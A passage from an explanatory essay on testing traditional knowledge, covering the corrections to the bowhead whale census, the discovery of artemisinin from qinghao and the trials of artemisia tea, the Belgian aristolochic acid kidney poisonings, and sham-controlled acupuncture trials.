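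Hydrophones have since tracked bowheads under the ice as far as 20 kilometres from its edge. Observers can see only about four kilometres, so the census uses the whales' calls to correct for those farther away. The department's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census* describes this correction. If observers estimate that 600 whales passed within view, and a quarter of the calls came from farther out, the total is 600 divided by 0.75, or 800. This assumes that distant whales call about as often as near ones. The census corrects separately for hours when nobody was watching and for whales within view that observers missed.

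The IWC accepted corrections for closed leads and for distance. According to the wildlife department, these corrections roughly doubled the estimates, and the IWC raised the quota. Counting a closed lead as empty had wrongly dismissed what the hunters knew, but only partly, because the Scientific Committee had allowed for some unseen whales from the start.

### How a whale breathes through ice

The 1985 observers also saw how the whales breathed where new ice covered the water. The ice was 14 to 18 centimetres thick, strong enough to hold three men with a snow machine and a loaded sled. A whale would press the top of its head slowly against the underside until the ice cracked and rose into a mound about a metre long, with a small ragged hole in the middle. The whale breathed through the hole. One square kilometre had between 50 and 100 of these mounds, and later whales reused many of them.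 Observers a few hundred metres away often heard a whale breathe without seeing it.

The whales' anatomy fits this behaviour. A bowhead's blowhole sticks up from its head, over a pad of tough tissue up to 25 centimetres thick, and the skin around it is often scraped.

Brower told the researchers that in the 1930s a crew had seen a bowhead break through about 60 centimetres of ice, roughly three times the thickness the researchers had observed whales breaking. The claim still depends on the crew's word, and the fact that the hunters were right about the migration does not confirm it.

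Decades-old reports of this kind deserve some weight, though. *Traditional Knowledge of the Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus) around St. Lawrence Island* (Noongwook, Huntington and George, 2007) describes how Yupik whalers in the Bering Sea name the people who passed a story on to them, and call it a fact only once their own experience confirms it. In 1972 some of these whalers began hunting again at a site their families had left a generation or more earlier. They succeeded using what they had been taught about the whales and ice there, although nobody alive had hunted whales at the site.

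Bowheads can't get through all ice. In 1985 they seem to have swum around a large floe 10 to 20 metres thick, perhaps after hearing their own calls echo off it. In 1980 heavy ice near the Bering Strait held up the migration for about a month, and older records describe whales that became trapped and drowned.

### Better counts and more whales

According to NOAA Fisheries, researchers have corrected the ice-based counts back to 1978. The corrected estimate for that year is 4,765, with a standard error of about 30%, so the 95% range is very roughly 2,700 to 8,500. The figures for 2001 to 2011 come from the wildlife department's *Ice-Based Census*, and those for 2019 come from Goetz, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *Bowhead and Beluga Distribution and Abundance Aerial Survey Field Report, 2025*. The 1977 range was the Scientific Committee's judgement, while the other ranges are statistical.

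| Year | Main method | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Watching from the ice | 1,300 | 600–2,000 |
| 1978 | Watching from the ice, corrected later | 4,765 | about 2,700–8,500 |
| 2001 | Watching and listening from the ice | 10,470 | 8,100–13,500 |
| 2004 | Aerial photographs | 12,634 | 7,900–19,700 |
| 2011 | Watching and listening from the ice | 16,892 | 15,704–18,928 |
| 2019 | Watching from the ice | 14,025 | 8,964–21,942 |
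| 2019 | Aerial survey | 17,175 | 10,793–27,330 |

Between 1977 and 2011 the estimate rose thirteenfold, but the hunters should not get credit for all of that, because the population was also growing. The first two rows help to separate growth from better methods. A whale population hardly changes in one year, so the jump from 1,300 to 4,765, a factor of about 3.7, must come almost entirely from better methods. The further rise to 16,892 is a factor of about 3.5, and most of it should be real growth, since researchers had corrected both of those counts for missed whales. This split is rough because the 1978 number is uncertain. If the true number was near the bottom of its range, better methods account for a factor of about two and growth for about six, and if it was near the top, those factors are reversed.

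The hunters' claim does not explain the whole improvement in method either. If allowing for closed leads and distant whales doubled the estimates, the rest of the 3.7-fold difference presumably came from fuller watches and better statistics.

The growth is visible only over many years of counts. The corrected estimates were 5,762 for 1985, 8,917 for 1986 and 5,298 for 1987, and a population of slow-breeding whales can't rise and fall that fast. The wildlife department puts growth at 3.4% a year up to 2001, with a range of 1.7 to 5.0%, and at about 3.7% after the 2011 count. At 3.7%, a population of 4,765 would reach about 15,800 in 33 years, which is close to the 2011 estimate.

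Whalers on St. Lawrence Island provided separate evidence that the population was growing. They told Noongwook and colleagues that in the mid-twentieth century they might wait all day hoping to see one whale. From the 1960s they saw more whales, and more young ones. Changes in the sea ice may have brought some of the whales closer to the island, but that would not explain the increase in young whales as easily.

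The corrected numbers also make the 1977 hunt look less dangerous. The 111 whales struck that year were 8.5% of a population of 1,300, but only 2.3% of 4,765. A population growing at more than 3% a year could probably have survived that. But if the population was at the bottom of the 1978 range, the hunters struck about 4% of it, so the scientists had some reason to worry. They were also right that commercial whaling had left the population far below its original size.

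The department that runs the census has said that maintaining the hunters' quota is one of its main goals, so the 2019 aerial survey is a useful check. Federal scientists flew it separately, in summer, and did not rely on the observers or hydrophones at Utqiaġvik. Its estimate was somewhat higher than the ice-based estimate, and the ranges of the two estimates overlap widely.

Observers on the ice counted more whales in 2025 than in any earlier season, and over 1,000 more than in 2011, according to the department's newsletter, *The Towline* (2025). The biologist leading the count thought the final estimate might be around 20,000 or more, according to KTOO's *Scientists and Inupiaq hunters count bowhead whales* (2025). That summer's aerial survey recorded 332 bowheads, compared with 440 in 2019. Goetz and colleagues caution that ice, viewing conditions and changes to the survey could explain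 the drop. The department plans to submit its estimate from the ice count to the IWC in 2027, and the aerial estimate is due around the middle of that year.

### What the census did not test

Researchers confirmed several of the hunters' other claims. Hunters said the spring migration passes Barrow in three groups, and measurements from aerial photographs showed mostly adolescent whales first, then middle-sized ones, then mainly large females with their young. Hunters also said some bowheads spend the summer near Barrow instead of going on to Canada, and researchers found them there in surveys from ships and aircraft.

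All of these claims concern where whales go and when, but the hunters' knowledge includes much else. Brower's oral biography is called *The Whales, They Give Themselves* (announced in Hill 2004, *New book on Brower family*). In Iñupiaq tradition, whales are aware of how people behave and give themselves to hunters who treat them, and each other, properly. The census did not test this, and the hunters' success in predicting where whales would be is not evidence for it. Noongwook and colleagues likewise limited their study to ecology. They acknowledge that knowledge loses some of its associations when taken out of its setting, and some of its detail when translated from Yupik.

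Researchers have measured one small part of how whales respond to people. In 2019 hunters often used motorboats near the observers, and no hydrophones were running that spring to detect whales the observers missed. Givens, George and colleagues first estimated 12,505 whales in *Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whale (Balaena mysticetus) abundance estimate*. A later analysis, *Correcting the 2019 survey abundance of Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whales*, compared the number of whales passing with the boat noise over the previous few hours. Correcting for the disturbance raised the estimate by about 12%, to the 14,025 in the table. A dislike of the noise would be enough to explain why whales keep away from engines.

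## Two plants from Chinese medicine: artemisinin and the Belgian kidney poisonings

Iñupiat hunters and government biologists disagreed about how many bowheads there were, but they agreed on which animal they were counting. In traditional Chinese medicine, though, one name for an illness or herb often covers several that modern medicine and botany distinguish, so anyone testing a remedy first has to work out what to test. One of its fever herbs led to the main malaria drugs in use today. Another herb shares its name with a poisonous plant, and a mix-up between the two destroyed the kidneys of dozens of people in Belgium.

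### An old name for fevers that come and go

Malaria is an infection with *Plasmodium*, a single-celled parasite carried by mosquitoes. The parasites multiply inside red blood cells and burst out of them, often every 48 or 72 hours, causing attacks of chills and fever. Chinese physicians described such attacks more than two thousand years ago and called the illness *nüe*. *Malaria in China* (Miao, 2025) cites an ancient dictionary that defines *nüe* as intermittent chills and fever.

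*Nüe* and malaria overlap only partly. According to the American Historical Association's *Disease, Disorder, and the Longue Durée in China*, classical Chinese physicians identified disorders mainly by patterns of symptoms, while later doctors tended to identify a disease with the microbe that causes it. Infections other than malaria also cause fevers that come and go. The deadliest malaria parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, can affect the brain and cause convulsions, which a physician looking for periodic fevers might take for a different illness. The anthropologist Elisabeth Hsu writes that premodern Chinese medical texts have no equivalent for "malaria".

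Dictionaries later made this gap harder to see. Nineteenth-century compilers translated the English word "ague" as *nüe* or by its symptoms, and "malaria" as *zhang*, the poisonous vapours of hills and marshes. In 1921 a committee on medical terms chose *nüe* for both. So modern readers who find *nüe* in an old text can easily assume that its author was writing about *Plasmodium*.

Tu Youyou, the chemist who shared the 2015 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering artemisinin, encouraged this reading in her Nobel lecture, *Artemisinin* (Tu, 2015). She translated *nüe xie* as "pathogen of malaria disease", although she had just translated *xie* in another phrase as "evil". The old physicians blamed bad air, much as Europeans did. Their explanation made little difference to the search for a drug, because many people with *nüe* had malaria, so a herb that helped them was worth trying on the parasite.

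### Six plants called qinghao

The herb, *qinghao*, appears in about 350 recipes from dynastic China, including some for fevers of every kind, according to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Three Qinghao Formulae for Treating Epidemics (wen yi)*. The old books seldom specify which plant or which part of it to use. Tu lists six species of *Artemisia*, the wormwood genus, that practitioners used as qinghao. When she began her research, the official Chinese pharmacopoeia included two of them, and people were still prescribing the other four.

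Her team compared extracts of all six by thin-layer chromatography, which separates the ingredients of a mixture as they move up a coated plate. Only sweet wormwood, *Artemisia annua*, left a mark at the same height as pure artemisinin, the compound that kills the parasite. Plants from tropical Hainan contained more of it than plants from Beijing.

*A. annua* may not be the original qinghao. According to a review that the World Health Organization prepared for its malaria advisers (WHO, 2019), some scholars think people in ancient China used *A. apiacea*, which contains only a little artemisinin. By the eleventh century, Chinese scholars could tell the two species apart, and they recommended *A. apiacea* for some feverish conditions.

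An outcome test of "qinghao" therefore tested whichever plant the researcher had bought. Someone with the wrong species, or a weak batch of the right one, could have found no effect and given up on the herb.

### From two thousand recipes to one extract

In the 1960s malaria parasites in South-East Asia were becoming resistant to chloroquine, the standard drug, and North Vietnam asked China to help protect its troops. In 1967 China set up a secret research programme called Project 523, named after its starting date, 23 May. More than 500 scientists screened several thousand compounds in two years and found no effective drug. By Tu's account, an American army programme had screened more than 214,000 compounds by 1972 without a breakthrough.

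In 1969 Tu became head of a Project 523 group at the Academy of Traditional Chinese Medicine in Beijing. She had trained in pharmacy and then spent two and a half years studying Chinese medicine. Within three months she collected more than 2,000 recipes from old books, folk medicine and experienced practitioners, and narrowed them to 640. Her group then tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on mice with a rodent form of malaria (Tu, 2011, *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine*). Few showed promise. One qinghao extract did, but the group could not repeat the result.

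Tu went back to the old books. The fourth-century physician Ge Hong had told patients to soak a handful of qinghao in water, wring it out and drink all the juice. People usually boiled herbs, and the group's extraction method also used heat. Tu guessed that the heat was destroying the active ingredient. In September 1971 her group began extracting qinghao at low temperatures, using ether as one of the solvents. They then removed the acidic part of the ether extract, which was toxic and had no effect on the parasites.

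On 4 October 1971 they found that the remaining part, sample 191, was 100% effective in mice at a dose of one gram per kilogram of body weight for three days. It worked equally well in monkeys that winter. Tu and her colleagues then took the extract themselves to check that it was safe. Between August and October 1972 they gave it to 30 patients, 21 in Hainan and nine in Beijing. Tu said in her lecture that the treatment succeeded in all 30. A Project 523 bulletin from that November reported only that it was over 90% effective in the Hainan patients.

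The group isolated artemisinin itself that same month. When they tried it on patients in 1973, the results were disappointing. They found that the tablets were not breaking up properly, and switched to capsules, which worked. The chemists also found that the drug's effect depends on a pair of oxygen atoms bonded to each other. When they removed one of the two, the compound could no longer clear the parasites.

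Any of these early failures could have led the researchers to wrongly dismiss the plant. The plant did contain a powerful drug, but no test could show this until the researchers had the right species, the right solvent and a tablet or capsule that dissolved.

### What Ge Hong's patients drank

Tu's explanation about heat is probably too simple. In *Ancient Chinese Methods Are Remarkably Effective for the Preparation of Artemisinin-Rich Extracts* (2010), Wright, Linley and colleagues grew a high-yielding variety of *A. annua* and prepared it in several ways, including as juices and a tea. They tested the juices on infected mice, but not the tea.

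| Preparation | Artemisinin per litre | Share of the herb's artemisinin extracted | Reduction of parasites in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water on dried herb | 14.5 mg | 53.8% | not tested |
| Fresh herb, soaked 2 hours and wrung | 45.9 mg | 4.5% | none |
| Fresh herb, soaked 12 hours and wrung | 72.6 mg | 7.3% | none |
| Fresh herb, pounded and squeezed | 293 mg | 14.9% | 52–96%, depending on dose |

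The tea was weak because it contained a lot of water for the amount of herb. The boiling water had extracted more than half of the artemisinin, so it can't have destroyed most of it, although other researchers have found that ten minutes of boiling lowers the yield. Artemisinin barely dissolves in water but dissolves in ether, and Tu reported that qinghao extracts made with other solvents had no comparable effect in the same tests. So Ge Hong's sentence led Tu to the right experiment, but perhaps partly for the wrong reason, since the change of solvent may have mattered at least as much as the lower temperature.

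Ge Hong's own recipe would probably have failed Tu's mouse test. The wrung juice had no effect on infected mice, though the researchers could give each mouse only 1.5 millilitres of it. A human patient would not have received much artemisinin either. Tu translated Ge Hong's two *sheng* of water as two litres, but Wright and colleagues put the *sheng* at 0.2 litres, for a total of 0.4 litres. Even if all of that were as strong as the best wrung juice, which had 72.6 milligrams of artemisinin per litre, it would contain only 29 milligrams. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that a 50-kilogram adult needs 100 milligrams a day, and Chinese researchers used about 500.

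The juices did kill parasites in laboratory dishes at lower artemisinin concentrations than pure artemisinin required, so other ingredients may help. Still, a patient who followed Ge Hong's instructions was probably more likely to feel better for a while than to be cured.

### What the success supports

Project 523 showed that an extract of one species, and then a single compound from it, clears malaria parasites from people's blood. It did not test the theory behind the recipes, in which qinghao clears "deficient heat" and cools the blood. It also did not test the herb's other uses, such as for itching, lice and poor eyesight, which are listed in China's oldest herbal. The herb's effect on malaria parasites is no evidence for any of these.

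Tu pointed out that Chinese medicine rarely treats a specific disease with one herb. A practitioner normally assesses the patient's whole pattern of symptoms and prescribes a mixture to match. Treatment with artemisinin involves neither the assessment nor the mixture, and Butler (2019) discusses whether the doctrines of Chinese medicine allow for a single active ingredient at all. Researchers could separate the drug from the theory by putting the pure compound in a capsule, whereas with acupuncture they have to rely on sham-controlled trials.

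Some of what they discarded may have been useful. Old recipes usually combined *A. annua* with other herbs, and *The Biosynthesis of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu) and the Phytochemistry of Artemisia annua* suggests that the missing herbs may explain why hot infusions of the plant alone did not help infected mice.

A folk recipe from Jiangsu province shows how hard it can be to tell which instructions matter without chemistry. The recipe is to pick the leaves on the day of the Dragon Boat Festival, dry them in the shade and mix them with an equal amount of powdered cinnamon bark. The patient takes the powder before dawn on the day of an attack, with warm wine during the chills and cold wine during the fever. Drying in the shade makes chemical sense, because artemisinin breaks down in hot storage. The picking date makes less sense, because the festival falls in early summer and the plant contains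 the most artemisinin around the time it flowers, later in the year.

Artemisinin's success is also weak evidence for the recipes that nobody tested. How much it should raise our hopes for them depends on how often herbs from such lists work, and most of the 200 or so that Tu's group tried did not. Tu mentions another success, arsenic trioxide, which doctors now use against a form of leukaemia, but the evidence for it comes from trials in leukaemia patients, and artemisinin's success does not strengthen that evidence.

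### Artemisia tea

Some campaigners argue that people in Africa should grow *A. annua* and drink it as tea, because malaria drugs there can be expensive, hard to get or of poor quality. They also say that other compounds in the plant strengthen the artemisinin. Doctors normally treat malaria with *artemisinin-based combination therapy*, which pairs a fast-acting relative of artemisinin with a second drug that stays in the body longer. They need the second drug because the body removes half of a dose of artemisinin in one to three hours, and faster with each day of treatment, so parasites that survive can multiply again.

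Tea therefore looks better after a week than after a month. WHO's review describes a small trial in Tanzania in which seven of ten tea drinkers had no detectable parasites on day 7, but nine of the ten had them on day 28. In a larger trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, parasites had returned by day 35 in 42 of 62 tea drinkers, compared with 7 of 34 patients who took quinine. A study in Benin reported a 100% cure rate at day 28, but it had no comparison group, and 22 of its 130 patients did not complete it.

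The Congolese doctor Jérôme Munyangi and his colleagues ran the largest trial of the tea, enrolling 957 patients in 2015. They reported that on day 28 parasites were present in 3.6% of those who drank *A. annua* tea and 65.7% of those who took a standard drug combination. WHO's reviewers noted that the same drug combination had cured at least 95% of patients in other Congolese studies. Munyangi's team also reported that tea made from *A. afra*, an African species with no artemisinin, cured almost 89%.

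The French public health doctor André Gillibert asked for the trial's data, and the plant biologist Pamela Weathers, one of its authors, sent it to him. According to Retraction Watch's *A bitter aftertaste* (2020), Gillibert found identical temperatures and parasite counts repeated through the columns, and rows that did not line up. Weathers said the data was authentic and attributed the repeats to an old way of rounding parasite counts. Another author, Lucile Cornet-Vernet, suspected that a local health official had corrupted the results. The journal retracted the trial because of concerns about its ethics approval, the patients' consent and the reliability of the data.

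Munyangi has since become more cautious about the tea. In *Phytochemical synergy in artemisia annua herbal tea against malaria* (2026), Munyangi wa Nkola, Akilimali Zalagile and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and still argue that the whole plant may slow resistance. But in trials that directly reported cure rates at day 28, the rate for tea was at least 84 percentage points lower than for combination therapy. They conclude that the tea should not replace the standard drugs.

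WHO's review also describes a test of whether the plant's other compounds help. Researchers made extracts from mutant plants that lacked flavonoids, the compounds advocates mention most often, and from others that had almost no artemisinin. In laboratory dishes, the extracts without flavonoids killed parasites as well as normal ones did, but those with little artemisinin had almost no effect. The test could not show whether flavonoids help the body absorb artemisinin.

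WHO's *The use of non-pharmaceutical forms of Artemisia* (2019) advises against using *Artemisia* plant material in any form to prevent or treat malaria. The amount of artemisinin in the plant material varies and is often too low to kill all the parasites, and widespread use of weak doses could help resistant parasites spread. Artemisinin's success is good evidence for the purified drug, but treating it as evidence for the tea is a false endorsement.

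### Fangji and the slimming pills

In 1992 doctors in Brussels reported that several women had suffered rapid kidney failure. They had all taken slimming pills containing Chinese herbs from the same clinic. The first two patients had taken the pills for more than a year, according to *Assessment of the Role of Renal Organic Anion Transporters in Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*. Samples of the women's kidneys showed heavy scarring and the loss of many tubules, the tiny tubes in which urine forms. The women needed dialysis or a transplant within a couple of months of falling ill.

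The pills were supposed to contain *Stephania tetrandra*, but chemical analysis showed that they contained *Aristolochia fangchi* instead. *An Integrated View of Aristolochic Acid Nephropathy* traces the mistake to the plants' Chinese names, *han fang ji* and *guang fang ji*. People call both plants *fangji*, although they belong to different botanical families. The mix-up poisoned patients, a worse result than the weak remedy that came from using the wrong plant as qinghao.

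Doctors identified about 100 cases in Belgium, and half of those patients needed dialysis or a transplant, according to *Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury*. *Systematic Overview of Aristolochic Acids* reports that more than 40% of patients with the kidney disease later developed cancer in the lining of the urinary tract. The rate among everyone who took the pills was probably lower.

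The poison is aristolochic acid. It builds up in the cells of the kidney's tubules, where enzymes turn it into a reactive form that attaches to DNA. Damaged cells may die and leave scar tissue, or they may survive and copy their DNA incorrectly, which can start a cancer. Researchers found the attached fragments, known as *DNA adducts*, in the patients' kidneys. *DNA Adducts Formed by Aristolochic Acid Are Unique Biomarkers of Exposure* explains that they are specific to this poison, so they are evidence of exposure to it. In 2012 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed aristolochic acid as a cause of cancer in humans.

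Officials and doctors at first blamed the wrong things. Belgium banned *Stephania tetrandra*, the herb that should have been in the pills, and doctors called the disease "Chinese herb nephropathy". The ban was reasonable while nobody could be sure which plant a shipment contained. But the name cast suspicion on every Chinese herb, including thousands that contain no aristolochic acid, and doctors later changed it to "aristolochic acid nephropathy".

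### Why long use did not reveal the harm

People in many countries have long used remedies containing aristolochic acid. *Aristolochic Acid-Induced Nephrotoxicity* lists conditions they have been used to treat, ranging from eczema to high blood pressure. One might naturally assume that practitioners would have noticed if these remedies were destroying people's kidneys.

But kidneys have a lot of spare capacity, so people can lose much of their kidney function without feeling ill. The cancers take even longer to appear. *The growing use of herbal medicines* notes that cells repair these DNA adducts poorly and that the adducts can persist for years. By the time patients become ill, they may have long forgotten the complaint that led them to take the herb.

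Suppose a herbalist gives the root to 300 people over a 30-year career, and it ruins the kidneys of one in 50. That makes six people, or one every five years on average. The herbalist sees other patients feel better within days, but these six fall ill long after the treatment, perhaps in another town, with a disease that also affects people who never took the root. No single case would show that the root was the cause. To find the connection, someone would have to compare the rate of kidney failure among people who took the root with the rate among similar people who did not.

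The Brussels clinic accidentally made this comparison much easier. Many young women took the same pills at around the same time and developed the same unusual pattern of kidney damage, so doctors could trace what they had in common. Even then, nobody linked the pills to the plant's known dangers in time. Doctors had described aristolochic acid's effects on human kidneys in 1964, but people thought the pills contained a different herb.

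The harm from *Aristolochia* isn't confined to the Belgian pills. *Chinese Herbs Containing Aristolochic Acid Associated with Renal Failure and Urothelial Carcinoma* also reviews evidence of harm in Taiwan, both among people who took ordinary herbal mixtures and among herbalists who handled the plants at work. Defenders of the tradition could fairly reply that Chinese physicians never recommended taking *Aristolochia* every day for a year to lose weight, but that reply applies only to the Belgian pills.

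Long use still provides useful evidence about quick, obvious harms. If a root made most people vomit within an hour, practitioners would soon learn to avoid it or use less. But they would have little chance of noticing a cancer that appeared ten years later in a few of their patients.

Modern doctors also missed this poison. People in farming villages along the Danube and its tributaries developed a similar kidney disease without taking any Chinese medicine. Doctors knew about the disease from the 1950s, but took decades to establish that aristolochic acid was contaminating the villagers' food.

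## Acupuncture: separating a treatment from its theory

Unlike qinghao, acupuncture has no active compound that chemists can isolate. A practitioner examines a patient, talks to them and places needles in their body over several visits, and any of this might help. To find out whether the needles themselves matter, researchers first have to decide which ingredient is important according to the theory, then give some patients a *sham*, an imitation of the treatment that leaves that ingredient out.

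### What the theory predicts

In classical Chinese theory, a vital force called *qi* flows through the body along channels called meridians. The theory holds that pain arises where the flow is weak or blocked, and that a needle in the right place restores the flow. *Characteristics of Acupuncture Treatment Associated with Outcome* contrasts this approach with a Western style. Practitioners of the classical approach diagnose patients using patterns of symptoms and ideas such as yin and yang, while Western-style practitioners choose needle points based on nerves and anatomy.

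The theory is specific about where the needles go. *Effect of Acupuncture for Chronic Nonspecific Low Back Pain* (Yajima, Takayama and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 points used for back pain, 14 of them on the bladder channel. One of these is in the middle of the crease behind the knee, and another is in a hollow beside the outer ankle bone. According to the classical account, these points can affect the back because the channel also runs through it.

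Nobody has an agreed way to measure qi, so no trial tests it directly. But trials can test several claims that practitioners make:

- Needles at the listed points work better than needles elsewhere.
- Needles that pierce the skin work better than needles that only seem to.
- Points chosen for the individual patient work better than a fixed list.
- Acupuncture works better than no acupuncture.

The last claim could be true even if all the others were false, and it is the one that matters most to someone in pain.

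### How to fake a needle

To test whether location matters, researchers put needles at "non-points" chosen to avoid the channels. *Effect and clinical mechanism exploration of acupuncture intervention for chemotherapy-related cognitive impairment* places one sham point on the outer lower leg, between the stomach and gallbladder channels. *Efficacy of acupuncture on glucocorticoid-induced insomnia* instead moves two points on the wrist and ankle sideways by about 40 millimetres (two *cun*, a traditional unit).

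That rule would work badly on the lower back, where the points are close together. Yajima and colleagues' list includes one point 1.5 cun from the spine and another at the same level, 3 cun from the spine. Moving two cun outward from the first point would put the "wrong" place 3.5 cun from the spine, about a centimetre from the second point.

To test whether piercing the skin matters, researchers can use a needle with a blunt tip. When the practitioner taps it, the shaft slides up into the handle, so the needle seems to enter the skin. If the practitioner uses it at the same points as the real needles, only penetration differs.

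Researchers test whether acupuncture is better than no acupuncture by comparing patients who receive it with patients who stay on a waiting list or continue their usual care. This comparison measures the combined effect of the needles, the attention and the patient's hopes. It may also exaggerate the benefit, because patients who miss out may be disappointed and rate their pain as worse.

Many shams change several things at once. The practitioner inserts the needles shallowly, away from acupuncture points, and avoids producing *de qi*, the heavy or aching sensation that acupuncturists usually aim for. If real acupuncture does better than this sham, nobody can tell whether location, depth or sensation made the difference.

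### Why the acupuncturist usually knows

In a good drug trial, neither the doctor nor the patient knows who is taking the real pill. An acupuncturist can usually tell which needles are real, because a real needle meets resistance as it goes through the skin and a retractable fake does not. The acupuncturist may then unintentionally act more confidently with patients who get real needles, which could affect how those patients feel.

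Yajima's group designed three kinds of needle to solve this problem. One pierces the skin, one presses on it with a blunt tip, and one has a tip that doesn't touch it. All three look the same from outside, and silicone in the guide tube makes them feel alike to the person inserting them. In *Is Skin-Touch Sham Needle Not Placebo?*, Takayama, Yajima and colleagues (2015) asked an acupuncturist which of the two fake kinds he had used each time. He was right about 15 needles, wrong about 22, and couldn't tell with the other nine.

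These needles can hide from a trained acupuncturist whether they penetrate the skin, but not whether they are placed at acupuncture points, since the acupuncturist knows where the points are. Hiding penetration also changes the treatment slightly. Acupuncturists normally feel for the moment when the tissue grips the needle, but Yajima and colleagues could not ask them to aim for that without revealing which needles were real.

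### Two large back-pain trials

Haake, Muller and colleagues (2007), in *German acupuncture trials (GERAC) for chronic low back pain*, randomly assigned 1,162 patients at 340 outpatient practices to real acupuncture, sham acupuncture or conventional care, which combined drugs, physiotherapy and exercise. The patients had had back pain for an average of eight years. Those in both acupuncture groups had ten sessions, and five more if they had improved only partly. The review *Acupuncture therapy* describes the real treatment as deep needling at classical points to produce de qi, and the sham as shallow needling away from any known point.

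Patients counted as responders if, after six months, they scored at least a third better on a set of pain questions or at least 12% better on a test of back function. The response rate was 47.6% with real acupuncture, 44.2% with sham acupuncture and 27.4% with conventional care. The difference of 3.4 percentage points between real and sham acupuncture could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 10.3). Both clearly did better than conventional care.

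Conventional care was at a disadvantage, though. After eight years of pain, many patients had presumably tried it already. The researchers also counted anyone who used a forbidden extra treatment as a non-responder, however well they felt, and patients disappointed with their assigned group had more reason to seek extra treatment.

The German sham treatment still put needles into people. Dan Cherkin, an American researcher on back pain, and his colleagues avoided this in their 2009 study, *A randomized trial comparing acupuncture, simulated acupuncture, and usual care*. In the simulated treatment, practitioners pressed a toothpick against the skin at true acupuncture points, through the tube that normally guides a needle. The 638 patients had never had acupuncture. According to *Characteristics of patients with chronic back pain who benefit from acupuncture*, the researchers told them only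 that the study compared "different methods of stimulating acupuncture points".

| Treatment | Average improvement after 8 weeks, on a 23-point disability scale |
|---|---|
| Needles at points chosen for each patient | 4.4 |
| Needles at a fixed set of points | 4.5 |
| Toothpicks | 4.4 |
| Usual care | 2.1 |

Neither piercing the skin nor choosing points for each patient made any visible difference. In *Standardized versus Individualized Acupuncture for Chronic Low Back Pain* (2013), Pach, Yang-Strobel and colleagues also found no significant difference between individually chosen and fixed points among 150 patients. The doctor who treated them had trained in both Chinese and Western medicine, so unfamiliarity with the theory is unlikely to explain the result.

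### Pooling twenty thousand patients

A single trial can miss a small effect, so Vickers, Vertosick and colleagues (2017), in *Acupuncture for Chronic Pain*, combined 39 trials covering 20,827 patients who had headaches, osteoarthritis, or back, neck or shoulder pain. They obtained the original patient records for most of the trials, so they could analyse those records in the same way.

Vickers and colleagues measured effects in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely patients' scores vary. Real acupuncture did better than no acupuncture by about 0.5 standard deviations and better than a sham by about 0.2. They illustrate these effects with a typical trial in which patients start with a pain score of 60 out of 100.

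| | No acupuncture | Sham | Real acupuncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain score afterwards | 43 | 35 | 30 |
| Patients whose pain at least halved | 30% | 42.5% | 50% |

The patients who had real acupuncture improved by 30 points, but they would have improved by 17 without it. People tend to join a trial when their pain is bad, and many then improve anyway. The sham accounts for another eight points and real needling for the last five. A patient who credits the needles with all 30 points makes the same mistake as the person who credits a tonic for curing a cold.

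The pooled trials also give little support to the theory's claims about location. Real acupuncture did only 0.17 standard deviations better than shams that pierced the skin. Those shams typically differed from real acupuncture in depth and sensation as well as location, so location probably explains only part of that gap. Trials of traditional Chinese acupuncture did not produce clearly better results than trials of Western acupuncture, although there were too few trials to rule out a moderate difference.

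### Three readings of the same numbers

Critics say acupuncture works almost entirely through expectation and attention. David Colquhoun and Steven Novella called it a "theatrical placebo" in 2013. On this view, the last five points come from practitioners knowing which patients were getting real needles, and perhaps from patients guessing.

An experiment by Takayama and colleagues supports the part about expectation. They gave 23 healthy volunteers painful electric shocks on the forearm. Blunt needles pressing on the hand reduced the pain no more than needles whose tips did not touch the hand, or no needle at all. In an earlier experiment by the same group, both real needles and the same kind of blunt needle had relieved pain. The researchers suggest that expectation explains the difference, because the earlier volunteers had been told that they might get a real needle, while the later ones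 knew that they would not. But this compares only two small experiments, and results from brief shocks in volunteers from an acupuncture school may not apply to years of back pain.

Vickers and colleagues interpret their results differently. They accept that expectation and attention matter a lot, but they think needling has a small effect of its own. The average advantage over sham acupuncture is too large to be chance, and it hardly changed when they left out trials in which patients might have guessed their group. It is also similar to the advantage of common anti-inflammatory painkillers over dummy pills. They put the painkillers' advantage at 0.23 standard deviations for knee osteoarthritis and less than 0.20 for chronic back pain.

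Leaving out those trials doesn't address the bias that could come from acupuncturists knowing which treatment they were giving. Smaller trials also tended to report larger effects against a sham, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Three trials by one Spanish team reported unusually large effects. Without them, the advantage over a sham falls from 0.30 to 0.19 for back and neck pain, and from 0.24 to 0.18 for osteoarthritis. A small effect of needling is plausible, but a small bias could produce the same numbers.

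Many acupuncturists prefer a third explanation, that the sham is itself a treatment. If shallow needles and pressure on the skin relieve pain, then comparing acupuncture with a sham underestimates its effect. Some Japanese acupuncturists never pierce the skin, so they might consider Cherkin's toothpicks a reasonable treatment. The usefulness of a control group depends on how well the researchers guess which parts of the treatment matter.

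In Cochrane Complementary Medicine's *What Actually Helps People?*, an interview published in November 2026, Cherkin recalls that acupuncturists who designed shams had assumed they were inert. They reconsidered after trials found that real and sham acupuncture both beat usual care and hardly differed from each other. The idea that shams have effects of their own deserves some suspicion because people adopted it after a disappointing result, but it may still be right. If it is, a sham that pierces the skin should be harder to beat than one that doesn't, which researchers can check.

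The pooled trials do not confirm this. Real acupuncture beat piercing shams by 0.17 standard deviations and other shams by 0.48, but the Spanish trials account for most of the difference. Without them, the 0.48 falls to 0.27, and the remaining gap could be chance. Even a reliable gap would not settle the matter. The critics would also predict one, because a needle that enters the skin is more convincing than one that does not.

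Takayama and colleagues' result counts against the idea that pressure on the skin relieves pain by itself, at least for brief shocks. They also point out that if touching the skin works as well as piercing it, practitioners have no good reason to pierce it. The problem is worse for the classical theory, because if needles in the wrong places relieve pain as well as needles in the right ones, the treatment is useful but the map of points is wrong. People can defend the practice by saying the sham is active, but then they can't use the trials to defend the theory.

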